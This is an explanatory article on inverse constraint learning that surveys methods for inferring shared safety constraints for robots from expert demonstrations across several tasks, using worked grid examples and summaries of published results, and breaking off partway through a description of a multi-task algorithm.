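# Learning shared safety constraints from several tasks and from questions to experts

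## Inferring a safety constraint from what an expert avoids

Inverse constraint learning infers an unknown safety constraint from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. It is used in machine learning and robotics, where a designer can usually say what a machine should achieve but struggles to list everything it must avoid. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a friend to make toast. Nobody adds that the plates should stay whole, because the friend already understands this, but a household robot does not. A program can try to infer the rule by observing what a person avoids doing while making toast carefully.

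An expert's avoidance can have many explanations. An expert who walks around a room instead of across it may be avoiding a wet patch, a loose cable or both. Researchers narrow the possibilities mainly by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint, or by asking the expert for specific demonstrations and for judgements about states whose safety is unclear. Both methods build on the case of one expert and one task.

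### Rewards, costs and thresholds

A delivery robot moves on a floor divided into square cells. Its state is the cell it stands on, and its actions are steps to neighbouring cells. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The designer expresses the goal with a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to states and actions. If every step earns −1, the policy with the highest total reward takes the shortest route. A task consists of a reward function, a start and a goal. The robot pursues it under given dynamics, which determine how each action changes the state.

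Safety enters through a second number. A cost attaches to a state and an action and counts towards breaking the safety constraint: say, 1 for each step onto a wet cell. A constrained Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

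Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward and $c$ the cost. If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, the constraint is hard, so the robot may never step on a wet cell. A threshold of 0.1 makes the constraint soft, so the robot could cross one wet cell in one out of ten runs.

The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between a route through a certain cell and a route around it, its occupancy at that cell is one half. Expected total cost is a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and so is expected reward. The expert's total therefore does not depend on the cost of any cell the expert never visits, which is the weakness of inferring a constraint from expert behavior.

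Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers rewards from behaviour and could express a hazard as a penalty. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use an example with two paths to show why learning a constraint can be safer. The shorter path earns 10 but crosses a suspect state, the longer earns 9, and the expert takes the longer. Either a ban on the suspect state or a penalty of 1.25 for entering it would explain this choice. If the reward of the longer path then falls to 8.5, a machine that learned the ban still takes that path, but one that learned the penalty takes the shorter path, which is worth 8.75 after the penalty, and enters the suspect state.

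### The inference from a better route not taken

Nearly all these methods assume that if a route would have earned more reward and a competent expert did not take it, something on it is probably forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this into a search problem. Their program samples routes that earn more reward than the demonstration and satisfy the known constraints, such as the dynamics and the start and goal. It then looks for a map that marks every cell the expert visited as safe and at least one cell on each sampled route as forbidden.

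Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a version of this inference for part of a route. Suppose an alternative stretch of actions starts from a state on the expert's path and earns more than the expert's own stretch, counting the best reward still safely obtainable from its end point. If every step were allowed, the expert could have done better by taking it, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal. So at least one step breaks the constraint. The proof does not identify which step, and it requires the expert to be optimal. Chou and colleagues relax this requirement. If the expert may fall short of the optimum by a known factor, they count only routes that beat the demonstration by more than that factor as evidence.

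A small example shows how much such an argument settles. Three cells of the robot's floor, A, B and C, may each be forbidden under a hard constraint, which gives $2^3=8$ candidate constraints. Every step earns −1. Three routes lead from start to goal:

- a shortcut of four steps, through both A and B;
- a detour of six steps, which touches none of the three cells;
- a roundabout way of eight steps, through C.

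The expert, who is optimal, takes the detour. If nothing were forbidden, or only C, the expert would have taken the shortcut and earned two points more. That rules out 2 candidates and leaves 6: A alone, B alone, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. The constraint is binding in this task, meaning that it lowers the expert's reward, and we can infer from the loss that at least one of A and B is forbidden. The task gives no information about C, because the way through C is worse than the detour and the expert would have avoided it even if it were allowed.

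A learner can make two kinds of error here. Suppose only cell B is forbidden, but the learner infers that only cell A is. Cell A is then a false hazard, a safe state that the learner marks as forbidden, and cell B is a missed hazard, a forbidden state that it marks as safe. Despite both errors, the learner reproduces the expert's route perfectly.

### Ranking the candidates by likelihood

The search of Chou and colleagues finds constraints that fit the demonstrations but offers no principled order among them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. They assume that the expert is noisily rational: the probability of a route $\xi$ is proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, so good routes are common and poor ones rare but never impossible. A set $F$ of forbidden states and actions deletes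 some routes and spreads their probability over the rest. For demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ that all respect $F$,

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid F)=\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\xi\ \text{allowed by}\ F}e^{R(\xi)} .$$

If any demonstration breaks $F$, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise the numerator does not depend on $F$, so the most likely constraint is the one that minimizes $Z(F)$. This constraint rules out as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

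On the robot's floor, the model without any constraint assigns a probability of about 87 per cent to the shortcut, 12 per cent to the detour and under 2 per cent to the route through C. Forbidding either A or B removes the same 87 per cent, so the two are tied.

Choosing the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely would forbid every state and action missing from them. Every route has some probability, so each ban on something the expert did not do raises the likelihood of the demonstrations a little. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint one element at a time. At each step, their algorithm adds the state, action or feature of the environment that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when an addition reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between the demonstrated and predicted routes, by less than a chosen threshold.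 Scobee and Sastry also show that $i$ additions remove at least a fraction $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ elements could remove. This fraction is 75 per cent for two elements and never less than about 63 per cent.

The stopping limit determines whether the algorithm also forbids C. Once A is forbidden in the example, the model predicts the detour on 88 per cent of runs and the way through C on the other 12. Forbidding C as well improves the fit by about 0.13, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, so the algorithm would forbid C too. It would never add B, since forbidding B no longer removes anything. The algorithm would therefore forbid A and C (or B and C, if the tie is broken the other way), although the optimal expert gave no information about C. The expert's absence from C counts as evidence because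 the model assumes a noisy expert, who would sometimes go there. A single demonstration is enough, because the measure of fit does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

Their experiments show both kinds of error. On a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found true constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents heading for the bottom-right corner had almost no reason to make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping limit, the fit looked excellent, but many of the selected constraints were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle in the middle of a floor. The algorithm detected only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three free cells as constraints.

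A list of cells does not work when states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but replaces the list with a neural network that estimates whether an action is allowed in a given state. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the method adds a term that favours sparse constraints, for the same reason Scobee and Sastry needed a stopping limit.

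### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption about the expert's noise and treat the problem as a game between two optimisation procedures. One chooses a policy, the other a cost function from a permitted class. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected sum of a function $f$ over the $T$ steps of a run under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. The game for a single task is

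$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of cost. The policy side tries to do at least as well as the expert at reward minus priced cost. The constraint side looks for the cost function under which the policy compares worst with the expert, and such a function puts its costs on lucrative behaviour that the expert passed up.

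In practice the two sides alternate. The program first trains a policy to maximise reward under the current guess at the cost function. It sets the threshold to the expert's total cost, so the policy must be at least as safe as the expert. During this training, $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the threshold and falls when it does not. The program then chooses the cost function $c$ with the largest average excess $J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$ over all policies $\pi_j$ trained so far, minus a regularising term that limits how much the choice changes between rounds. After $N$ rounds it keeps the cost function that does best on held-out data.

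Theorem 3.1 of the paper states what this achieves. Let the true cost function $c^*$ lie in the permitted class, and let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret of the constraint side, that is, how far its choices fell short, per round and per time step, of the best single cost function in hindsight. Then at least one of the $N$ cost functions leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

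The learner gets at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's true cost by at most $\bar\epsilon T$, which shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The threshold is chosen so that the expert's policy always satisfies it, so the best policy that satisfies it gets at least as much reward as the expert. Each trained policy has no excess cost under its own round's cost function. By the definition of regret, the average excess cost over the rounds under any other function in the class, including the true cost $c^*$, is then at most $\bar\epsilon T$, so the policy from at least one round meets this bound.

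The expert must be safe for this, but does not have to be optimal. The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best policy, and Kim and colleagues do not account for the errors that come from having finitely many demonstrations. A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only behaviour under the demonstrated reward $r$, and does not guarantee that the learned cost function resembles $c^*$. All six surviving candidates in the example satisfy the theorem's guarantee, because the robot takes the detour under each of them.

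Kim and colleagues recovered true constraints when they narrowed the class of candidates enough. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in two separate experiments, one with a speed limit and one with a ban on crossing to one side of a diagonal line. The learned constraint could only be a linear function of speed or of position, and in both cases it converged to the true value. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the recovered constraint was no longer exact, but the learner still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. Much of the narrowing to a single constraint came from the designers' choice of such a small class.

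### Why one task leaves the answer open

A richer class brings the ambiguity back, and a common feature of training makes it worse. Many reinforcement learning methods pay the learner a bonus for entropy, or randomness in its actions, to keep it exploring. Such a learner visits every state it can reach with some probability. In terms of occupancy measures, the constraint side of the game maximises

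$$\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big]\,c(s,a).$$

In states the expert never visited, $\rho_{\pi_E}$ is zero and the bracket is positive, so a higher cost there always increases the sum. The constraint side therefore does best by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, which on the robot's floor means A, B and C. This is the same absurd solution that the likelihood method gave, except that the randomness is now in the learner instead of in the model of the expert.

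Such a constraint does no harm in the demonstrated task, since the expert's route stays open, but it does harm when the reward changes. Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls the learner had to infer. When trained on a single task, their network learned walls that weren't there and that would have blocked more than half of the maze's ten tasks.

Designers can instead prefer small constraints. Liu and colleagues describe this as a standard remedy and illustrate it with a demonstration that three different constraints explain equally well. They regard the barrier that forces the expert onto a longer path as essential and the others as dispensable. But a preference for small constraints is an assumption about the world. On the robot's floor it yields A alone or B alone, so if both are forbidden, the learner will miss one of them. A more cautious learner risks marking safe areas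 as hazards instead. Determining which areas are forbidden takes evidence beyond the original demonstration, such as a second task in which the expert walks through A.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures themselves.

### Single-task methods in 2025 and 2026

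The survey by Liu and colleagues covers about eighteen methods, with extensions to random dynamics, scarce data and unknown rewards. Most testing has been in grid worlds and physics simulators, often with a constraint as simple as a limit on one coordinate. According to the survey, few researchers have studied transfer to real control problems, and methods that learn from a fixed dataset, with no further trials in the environment, are unstable and sensitive to their settings.

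Older algorithms have done poorly on harder simulated tasks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses 40 recorded human demonstrations for each of four tasks in which a simulated robot or car must avoid hazards. In a navigation task, a learner trained without safety constraints had an average safety cost of 49. The best-known neural method, in one of its two configurations, and a later variational version both did worse, at about 63. In a button-pressing task, the variational method cut the cost by 88 per cent but became too cautious to do the task, scoring −14 on reward where the human scored +14. The paper's own algorithm, SafeQIL, scores each action by its expected reward and an estimate of whether it leads back to states like the demonstrated ones. It lowered cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared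 with the unconstrained learner, but with a large loss of reward, and no learner matched the human's cost of zero. SafeQIL also doesn't produce an explicit constraint that a designer could inspect or combine with another reward.

In a paper from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues recover a constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's data, makes small random changes to the expert's actions inside that model, and keeps the variants that would have earned more as synthetic examples of unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe data. The comparison marks the worst-rated 15 per cent of every map as forbidden, so it tests where a method places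 the hazards, not whether it would forbid too much. When a planner used the maps, it violated the constraint in 4 to 9 per cent of time steps with CF-KKT, against 14 to 21 per cent with the earlier method.

CF-KKT needs a known reward, and it considers only variants close to the demonstrated path. It also has the same limit as the basic inference. A variant is evidence of a constraint only if it earns more reward than the expert's path, and no route through C on the robot's floor does.

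## What several tasks can and cannot tell apart

Suppose the expert on the robot's floor carries out a second task, with a new start and goal. The shortest route runs through B, and the expert takes it. If both tasks share a hard constraint, B must be allowed. That rules out four of the six candidates that survived the first task. Both remaining candidates forbid A, and one also forbids C.

Neither demonstration alone proves this. The first shows only that at least one of A and B is forbidden. In the second, the expert takes the shortest route, so the constraint is not binding, and a learner who saw only that task would have no reason to suspect a constraint. Whether C is forbidden remains unknown, because neither task gave the expert a reason to go there.

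### Visits and forgone rewards

The second task helped because a safe expert walked through B, which showed that B is not a hazard. A further task can also give evidence that a cell is a hazard the earlier tasks missed, if the expert again passes up a higher-reward route through it. This inference assumes that the expert is optimal or nearly so. A visit shows that a cell is safe even if the expert is slow or clumsy, as long as the expert is safe.

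With a hard constraint, known rewards, optimal experts and predictable dynamics, we can say exactly what a set of tasks settles. Let $V$ contain every cell known to be safe, including all cells that an expert visited in any task. A set of forbidden cells fits the demonstrations if it contains nothing from $V$ and at least one cell on every route that would have earned more than the expert's route in the same task. Two things follow:

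- A cell is certainly forbidden exactly when one of those better routes passes through it and otherwise stays inside $V$.
- A cell outside $V$ is never certainly safe, because forbidding everything outside $V$ always fits.

Once B joins $V$, the shortcut from the first task meets the condition for A. A third task could show whether C is safe in the same way, if its best route ran through C and otherwise only through cells in $V$. We would infer that C is safe if the expert took that route and forbidden if the expert went around C.

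Under a soft constraint a visit proves less. Costs are never negative here, so the cost of any one state and action, multiplied by the expert's occupancy there, cannot exceed the threshold:

$$c(s,a)\le \frac{\epsilon}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)} .$$

With a threshold of 0.1, if an expert crosses a cell on every run, its cost must be at most 0.1. If the expert crosses it on only one run in ten, its cost could be as high as 1, the full cost of a wet cell.

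*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that forgone rewards can be evidence of a constraint even when the learner does not know what the rewards were. Suppose one expert crosses a cell on half of all runs, another expert with a different task never crosses it, and they otherwise behave alike. The first expert could have copied the second but did not, so unless it was indifferent, crossing must increase reward in its task. If reward is linear in the frequency of crossing, then crossing more often would increase it further. An optimal expert would have done so if the constraint had allowed it, so crossing on more than half of all runs must be unsafe. This inference fails if the expert was indifferent. For example, if a task's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the expert's choice is no evidence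 that the alternatives are unsafe.

### When task-specific features cancel

Many features of a demonstration, such as the goal's position or which cells lie out of the way, come from the task rather than the constraint. A learner can separate them from the constraint if they vary across the demonstrated tasks while the constraint stays fixed. For example, the learner can rule out a false hazard on the robot's floor only if an expert crosses that cell in at least one task.

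How much variation a learner needs depends on how it combines the tasks. Suppose it infers a total reward for each of $K$ tasks, consisting of a task part $r_k$ and a shared part $s$ that stands for the constraint. Averaging the totals gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k+s)=s+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k .$$

The average isolates the constraint only if the task parts average to zero. Lindner and colleagues used this average as a baseline, but the condition fails in their grid worlds. Within each grid, the goal cells have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks, while other cells have a mean of 0. Averaging any number of these tasks would leave a reward of about 1 on every goal cell, and the learner would carry the old goals into a new task as if they were part of the constraint. If the learner knows each $r_k$, it can subtract it, so the task parts don't need to average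 to zero.

Having a variety of tasks matters even when the task rewards are known. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. The experts earned a known reward for each task plus a hidden reward common to all tasks, which in one version favoured moving the tip of the arm at a set speed. The learner had to recover the hidden reward. To test the recovered reward, they trained a new agent on it from scratch and checked whether the agent moved the tip at that speed.

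- With 60,000 demonstrations of one job and one target, the new agent missed the speed even on the same job and target.
- With 10,000 demonstrations for each of five targets, such as five positions of the drawer, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the speed on new targets. On other jobs they reached only 20 to 50 per cent.
- With six jobs and five targets for each, new agents on an unseen job averaged a speed of 0.69. The expert averaged 0.81, and an agent trained without the hidden reward averaged 0.32.

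Varying the drawer's position removed its effect from the learned reward, but whatever all drawer-closing has in common stayed in the reward until the job varied too. The amount of data does not explain the gain from one target to five, because the learner with five targets had fewer demonstrations in total. However, the hidden reward was a simple preference about speed, and a safety constraint that applies only in certain places could be harder to separate from the task.

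### What more tasks leave in place

Adding tasks does not help a learner tell a constraint from a habit that all the experts share. Suppose every expert keeps to the right of a corridor out of habit. No demonstration then shows that the cells on the left are safe. If keeping right also lengthens the route, the experts forgo reward, and a learner that assumes they are optimal will infer that the left side is forbidden. More tasks along the same corridor only add to the apparent evidence. This happens even when all the experts obey the same constraint.

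If no task gives the experts a reason to enter a place such as C, we also can't learn from their demonstrations whether it is forbidden, however many tasks they demonstrate. This uncertainty starts to matter when a new reward makes the route through C worth taking.

A third difficulty arises when a feature always accompanies the hazard. Suppose a yellow sign stands on every wet cell and nowhere else. Let $\phi_1(s)$ be 1 on wet cells and $\phi_2(s)$ be 1 on cells with a sign, and let the learner look for a cost $w_1\phi_1(s)+w_2\phi_2(s)$. Since the two features are equal everywhere on this floor, the cost depends only on the sum $w_1+w_2$, and no choice of start, goal or reward can show how that sum is split between the two weights. A learner that puts all the weight on the sign will avoid the wet cells on this floor but treat unmarked wet cells on another floor as safe.

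A less obvious difficulty is separating the hazard from the effects of the robot's dynamics. If the robot needs one cell to brake, a safe expert avoids arriving at speed on a wet cell or next to one. Kim and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same dynamics, so changing the reward does not remove this extra margin. As future work, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests collecting demonstrations under a variety of dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. This would remove the braking margin as long as some of the robots can stop in time. However, if even one of the learned constraints misses a real hazard, the combined constraint misses it too.

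### Why one shared penalty can fail

One way to combine tasks is to look for a single penalty that explains all the experts when added to each task's known reward. This can work for a hard constraint, since any penalty larger than the most an expert could gain by breaking the constraint keeps the learner from breaking it. Glazer and colleagues describe a hard constraint as a reward of minus infinity on the forbidden states. For a soft constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains all the experts, even if the learner knows every reward exactly.

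A problem with one state and one decision per run is enough to show this. Action $a$ costs 0, action $b$ costs 1, and the budget, which limits expected cost, is 0.5. In the first task $b$ earns 1 more than $a$, and in the second it earns 3 more. An expert who chooses $b$ with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p$ and gains $p$ in the first task or $3p$ in the second. Both gains grow with $p$, so both experts use the whole budget and choose $b$ half the time.

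Now remove the budget and subtract a penalty $q$ from the reward for $b$. In the first task the learner gains $p(1-q)$. It always chooses $b$ if $q$ is below 1 and never if $q$ is above 1. Only at exactly $q=1$ is the even mix optimal. In the second task the same holds at exactly $q=3$. No single penalty makes both experts optimal:

| Penalty on $b$ | First task ($b$ earns 1 more) | Second task ($b$ earns 3 more) |
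|---|---|---|
| 1 | any mix is optimal | always $b$, at twice the budget |
| 2 | never $b$ | always $b$, at twice the budget |
| 3 | never $b$ | any mix is optimal |
| above 3 | never $b$ | never $b$ |

A penalty above 3 is safe in both tasks, but the learner then gives up the 0.5 and 1.5 of reward that the experts earned within the budget.

This is a variant of Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues, which states that there may be no shared penalty that makes two experts optimal, even when their rewards are known. Their proof uses two actions, each with its own cost and a budget of one half, so the only safe policy is to choose each action with probability one half. The actions earn the same reward in one task, but their rewards differ by 1 in the other. The penalty would have to make the actions equally good in both tasks, and no shared penalty can do this.

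Proposition 1 concerns a single task and applies even when the penalty is the right size. With $q=1$ in the first task, the even mix is optimal, but so is choosing $b$ every time, which uses twice the budget. A decision problem of this kind always has an optimal policy without randomness if it has no constraint, but adding a constraint can make every optimal policy random. Lindner and colleagues conclude that in some problems, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer from an optimal expert also has unsafe optimal policies.

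Lindner and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments. In 10-by-10 grids that limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, adding a shared penalty to the known rewards produced policies that earned high reward but were unsafe. At a simulated road junction, where crashes also lowered the reward, learners that relied on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became substantially more frequent when the penalty was combined with a new reward. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. These learners were baselines for their own method, which confines the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated policies instead of penalising it.

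### One cost with a price for each task

Kim and colleagues reply that the impossibility result does not apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint differently for each task. All tasks share the cost function $c$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$, so the learner in task $k$ maximises $r_k-\lambda_k c$ instead of $r_k$ plus a common penalty. In the one-state problem, $c(a)=0$ and $c(b)=1$ work for both tasks, with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=3$. Each multiplier equals the reward the expert would gain per unit of extra budget. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.1 reward in the first task and 0.3 in the second, so no single multiplier fits both.

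Training adjusts each multiplier as it does for a single task, in proportion to the policy's cost minus the budget, so nobody has to know the right values in advance. In the first task, $\lambda_1$ starts at zero and the learner always chooses $b$, which exceeds the budget by 0.5, so $\lambda_1$ rises. Once it passes 1, the learner switches to $a$, which is 0.5 below the budget, so $\lambda_1$ falls. It keeps moving back and forth around 1, and in the second task $\lambda_2$ does the same around 3.

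This also deals with the problem in Proposition 1. The procedure returns a random choice among the policies from all rounds, rather than the last policy, which would either always choose $a$ or always choose $b$. Since the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the budget must shrink towards zero. In the long run, half of the policies therefore choose $b$, which gives the same even mix as the experts.

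With only one task, the separate multiplier is unnecessary. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can include it in the cost, as long as every positive multiple of a possible cost is also a possible cost. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then solves the same problem. On five simulated robots, their best version of this approach earned more reward before the first violation than an established method with a multiplier, and by most measures it also violated the constraint less often. But they add that a new task needs a new multiplier. A learner that saw only the first task would infer a cost of 1 for $b$. Using that cost as a fixed penalty fails in the second task, but using it with a budget of 0.5 and a new multiplier gives the right behaviour.

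Zhang and colleagues use even more multipliers when they know the mathematical form of the constraint and only need its parameters. All demonstrations share the parameters, but each has its own multiplier at each time step. A multiplier can be positive only where the expert is on the constraint's boundary, so a path that stays well inside the boundary shows that its own states are safe but does not help to locate the boundary. Their CF-KKT method, which represents the constraint with a neural network, allows less freedom because it computes the multiplier from the learned constraint. The same state and action therefore receive the same multiplier in every demonstration.

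### Splitting each learned reward

Multipliers for each task solve the problem of scale, but the learner still needs each task's reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, avoid this requirement by splitting a learned reward. Their algorithm infers a total reward $r$ from the demonstrations and writes it as $r=r_p+r_c$, where $r_p$ is the task part and $r_c$ is the constraint part, which is the negative of the cost. Many splits add up to the same total. To choose one, the algorithm uses a designer's list of features that describe the task, such as the distance to the goal. It finds the task part, built from these features alone, whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward, and takes the remainder as $r_c$. For a new task, the learner combines the new reward with $r_c$ and a new multiplier, and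 sets the limit on the cost just high enough to allow everything in the demonstrations.

In one test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. With new objects and new start and goal positions, it succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of trials, and its largest lead over the next best method was 72 per cent. A separate test in 100 simulated reaching environments may explain this success. The constraint part of what the algorithm learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with it and so still contained parts of the old task. A real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object safely after demonstrations with only the bar.

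In these experiments, the designer's list of task features does more to separate the task from the constraint than differences between tasks do. If the list is too short, parts of the task end up in the constraint. A list that is too long is more dangerous, because the algorithm attributes to the task everything that the task features can explain. Suppose the experts avoid an area near the goal because it is forbidden. If distance to the goal is a task feature, the algorithm can mistake some of that avoidance for a preference about distance, and that part can disappear when the task changes. Liu and colleagues' survey also notes that Jang and colleagues select these features by hand.

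## Learning one constraint from several tasks with known rewards

Separating the task from the constraint is easier if the designer knows the reward of every demonstrated task. An algorithm can then calculate how much reward the expert could have obtained on each task without the constraint, and look for one constraint that explains why the expert obtained less on every task. Chou and colleagues posed this problem in 2018. In their experiments, the tasks differ in start and goal, the rewards favour short or quick routes, and the algorithm knows the robot's dynamics.

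### Better routes as unsafe examples

An expert who is always safe provides no examples of unsafe routes, so the algorithm has to generate its own, using a technique called hit-and-run sampling. It starts from a route that earns more than the demonstration and changes it by a random amount in a random direction, such that the new route still obeys the dynamics, reaches the goal and earns more than the demonstration. It then repeats this from the new route. After many repetitions, the samples are spread evenly over all the better routes.

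A route that earns more reward than the demonstration shows only that some cell along it is forbidden. If the route differs from the demonstration at a single point, that new point must be forbidden, which is much stronger evidence and can rule out half of the remaining maps. The algorithm therefore also samples replacements for short stretches of the demonstration while holding the rest fixed.

It then gives each cell $i$ of the map an unknown $z_i$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe, and looks for values that satisfy

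$$\sum_{i\in D}z_i=0\ \text{ for every demonstration } D,\qquad \sum_{i\in U}z_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every better route } U .$$

This is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that meet a list of linear conditions. The conditions from all tasks go into the same list, so a visit in one task can determine which cell made a better route unsafe in another. Many maps may still meet the conditions, so the algorithm looks for cells that are forbidden on all of them. It sets each cell in turn to safe and checks whether the solver can still find a map. If the solver can't, the cell is certainly forbidden.

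Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped hazard, where the robot can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells and wants the shortest path. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, about 34 million. The number that remain falls as follows:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using visited cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
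| Using visited cells and better routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The experts crossed 17 of the 25 cells. Each of the other 8 could be safe or forbidden, so the visits alone leave 256 possible maps. Taking the better routes into account leaves only 3. In all 3, six of the 8 cells are forbidden, and so is at least one of the remaining two. No other choice of start and goal would show which map is correct, because no better route passes through just one of those two cells.

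Some states in a large hazard always remain uncertain. We can be certain that a state on a better route is forbidden only if we know that the states before and after it are safe, so it must lie within one step of safe ground. Chou and colleagues use this to prove that the certainly forbidden states form, at most, a shell around the edge of the hazard, no thicker than the robot's longest step. The unknown interior does not endanger a robot with the same step length, because it would have to land in the shell first. Gaps in the shell are a bigger problem. Along a long straight edge, a path that enters the hazard for just one step is never shorter than the safe path, so a reward for short paths never lets us be certain that the states there are forbidden.

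The method also depends on how well the expert performs. In one test, people steered a car in a driving simulator. The algorithm treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it beat the person's by more than 10 per cent, and assigned a probability for smaller margins. The resulting map had the largest error of any experiment in the paper. Chou and colleagues consider the grid the method's greatest shortcoming, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, a floor needs 100 cells, while the position and orientation of a gripper need a million.

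### From cells to boxes

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the grid with shapes that a few numbers describe, such as a box with unknown sides. The integer program solves for the sides of the box, requiring every demonstrated state to lie outside the hazard and at least one state on every better route to lie inside it.

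A learner that knows the shape of the hazard can draw conclusions about places no expert has visited. Suppose the hazard in a corridor is a single unbroken stretch known to include the 5-metre mark, and an expert has stood at the 3-metre mark, which shows that it is safe. Everything below 3 metres is then safe too, because a hazard that extended from 5 metres to below 3 would include the 3-metre mark.

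This made much larger problems feasible. With seven computer-generated demonstrations, the method recovered a six-dimensional limit on the position and orientation of a robot arm's gripper almost exactly. It found limits on a simulated quadrotor's three rotation speeds from two demonstrations. In a test where an arm pushed a block, the method used a simulator instead of equations of motion. With two demonstrations, it made no errors about the states it classified as certainly safe or unsafe. Chou and colleagues had chosen these demonstrations to be unusually informative. With five demonstrations from people moving the arm in virtual reality, the gap between the learned and true limits was larger.

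However, a wrong assumption about the shape can make even the certain conclusions false. If the designer does not know how many boxes the hazard needs, the algorithm adds boxes until some arrangement fits the data. In a test with a U-shaped hazard, two boxes fitted the first two demonstrations but covered safe ground, and the algorithm had to add another box to fit the third. Even when an arrangement fits all the data, the hazard may need more boxes, because part of the constraint may not have been binding in any demonstrated task.

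### A learner for each task and one constraint for all

Kim and colleagues wanted a method for robots whose runs last a thousand steps or more, where even sampling of all the better routes is impractical. They extended their single-task game so that each of $K$ tasks has its own policy and multiplier, while a single cost function has to serve them all:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K>0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_E^k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c).$$

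The algorithm proceeds in rounds:

1. Before the first round, it discards every cost function under which some expert is unsafe. It keeps only those with $J(\pi_E^k,c)\le 0$ for all $k$ and starts with one of them.
2. For each task, it trains a policy to maximise $r_k$ while keeping the expected cost under the current $c$ at or below zero. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda_k$ as in the single-task game.
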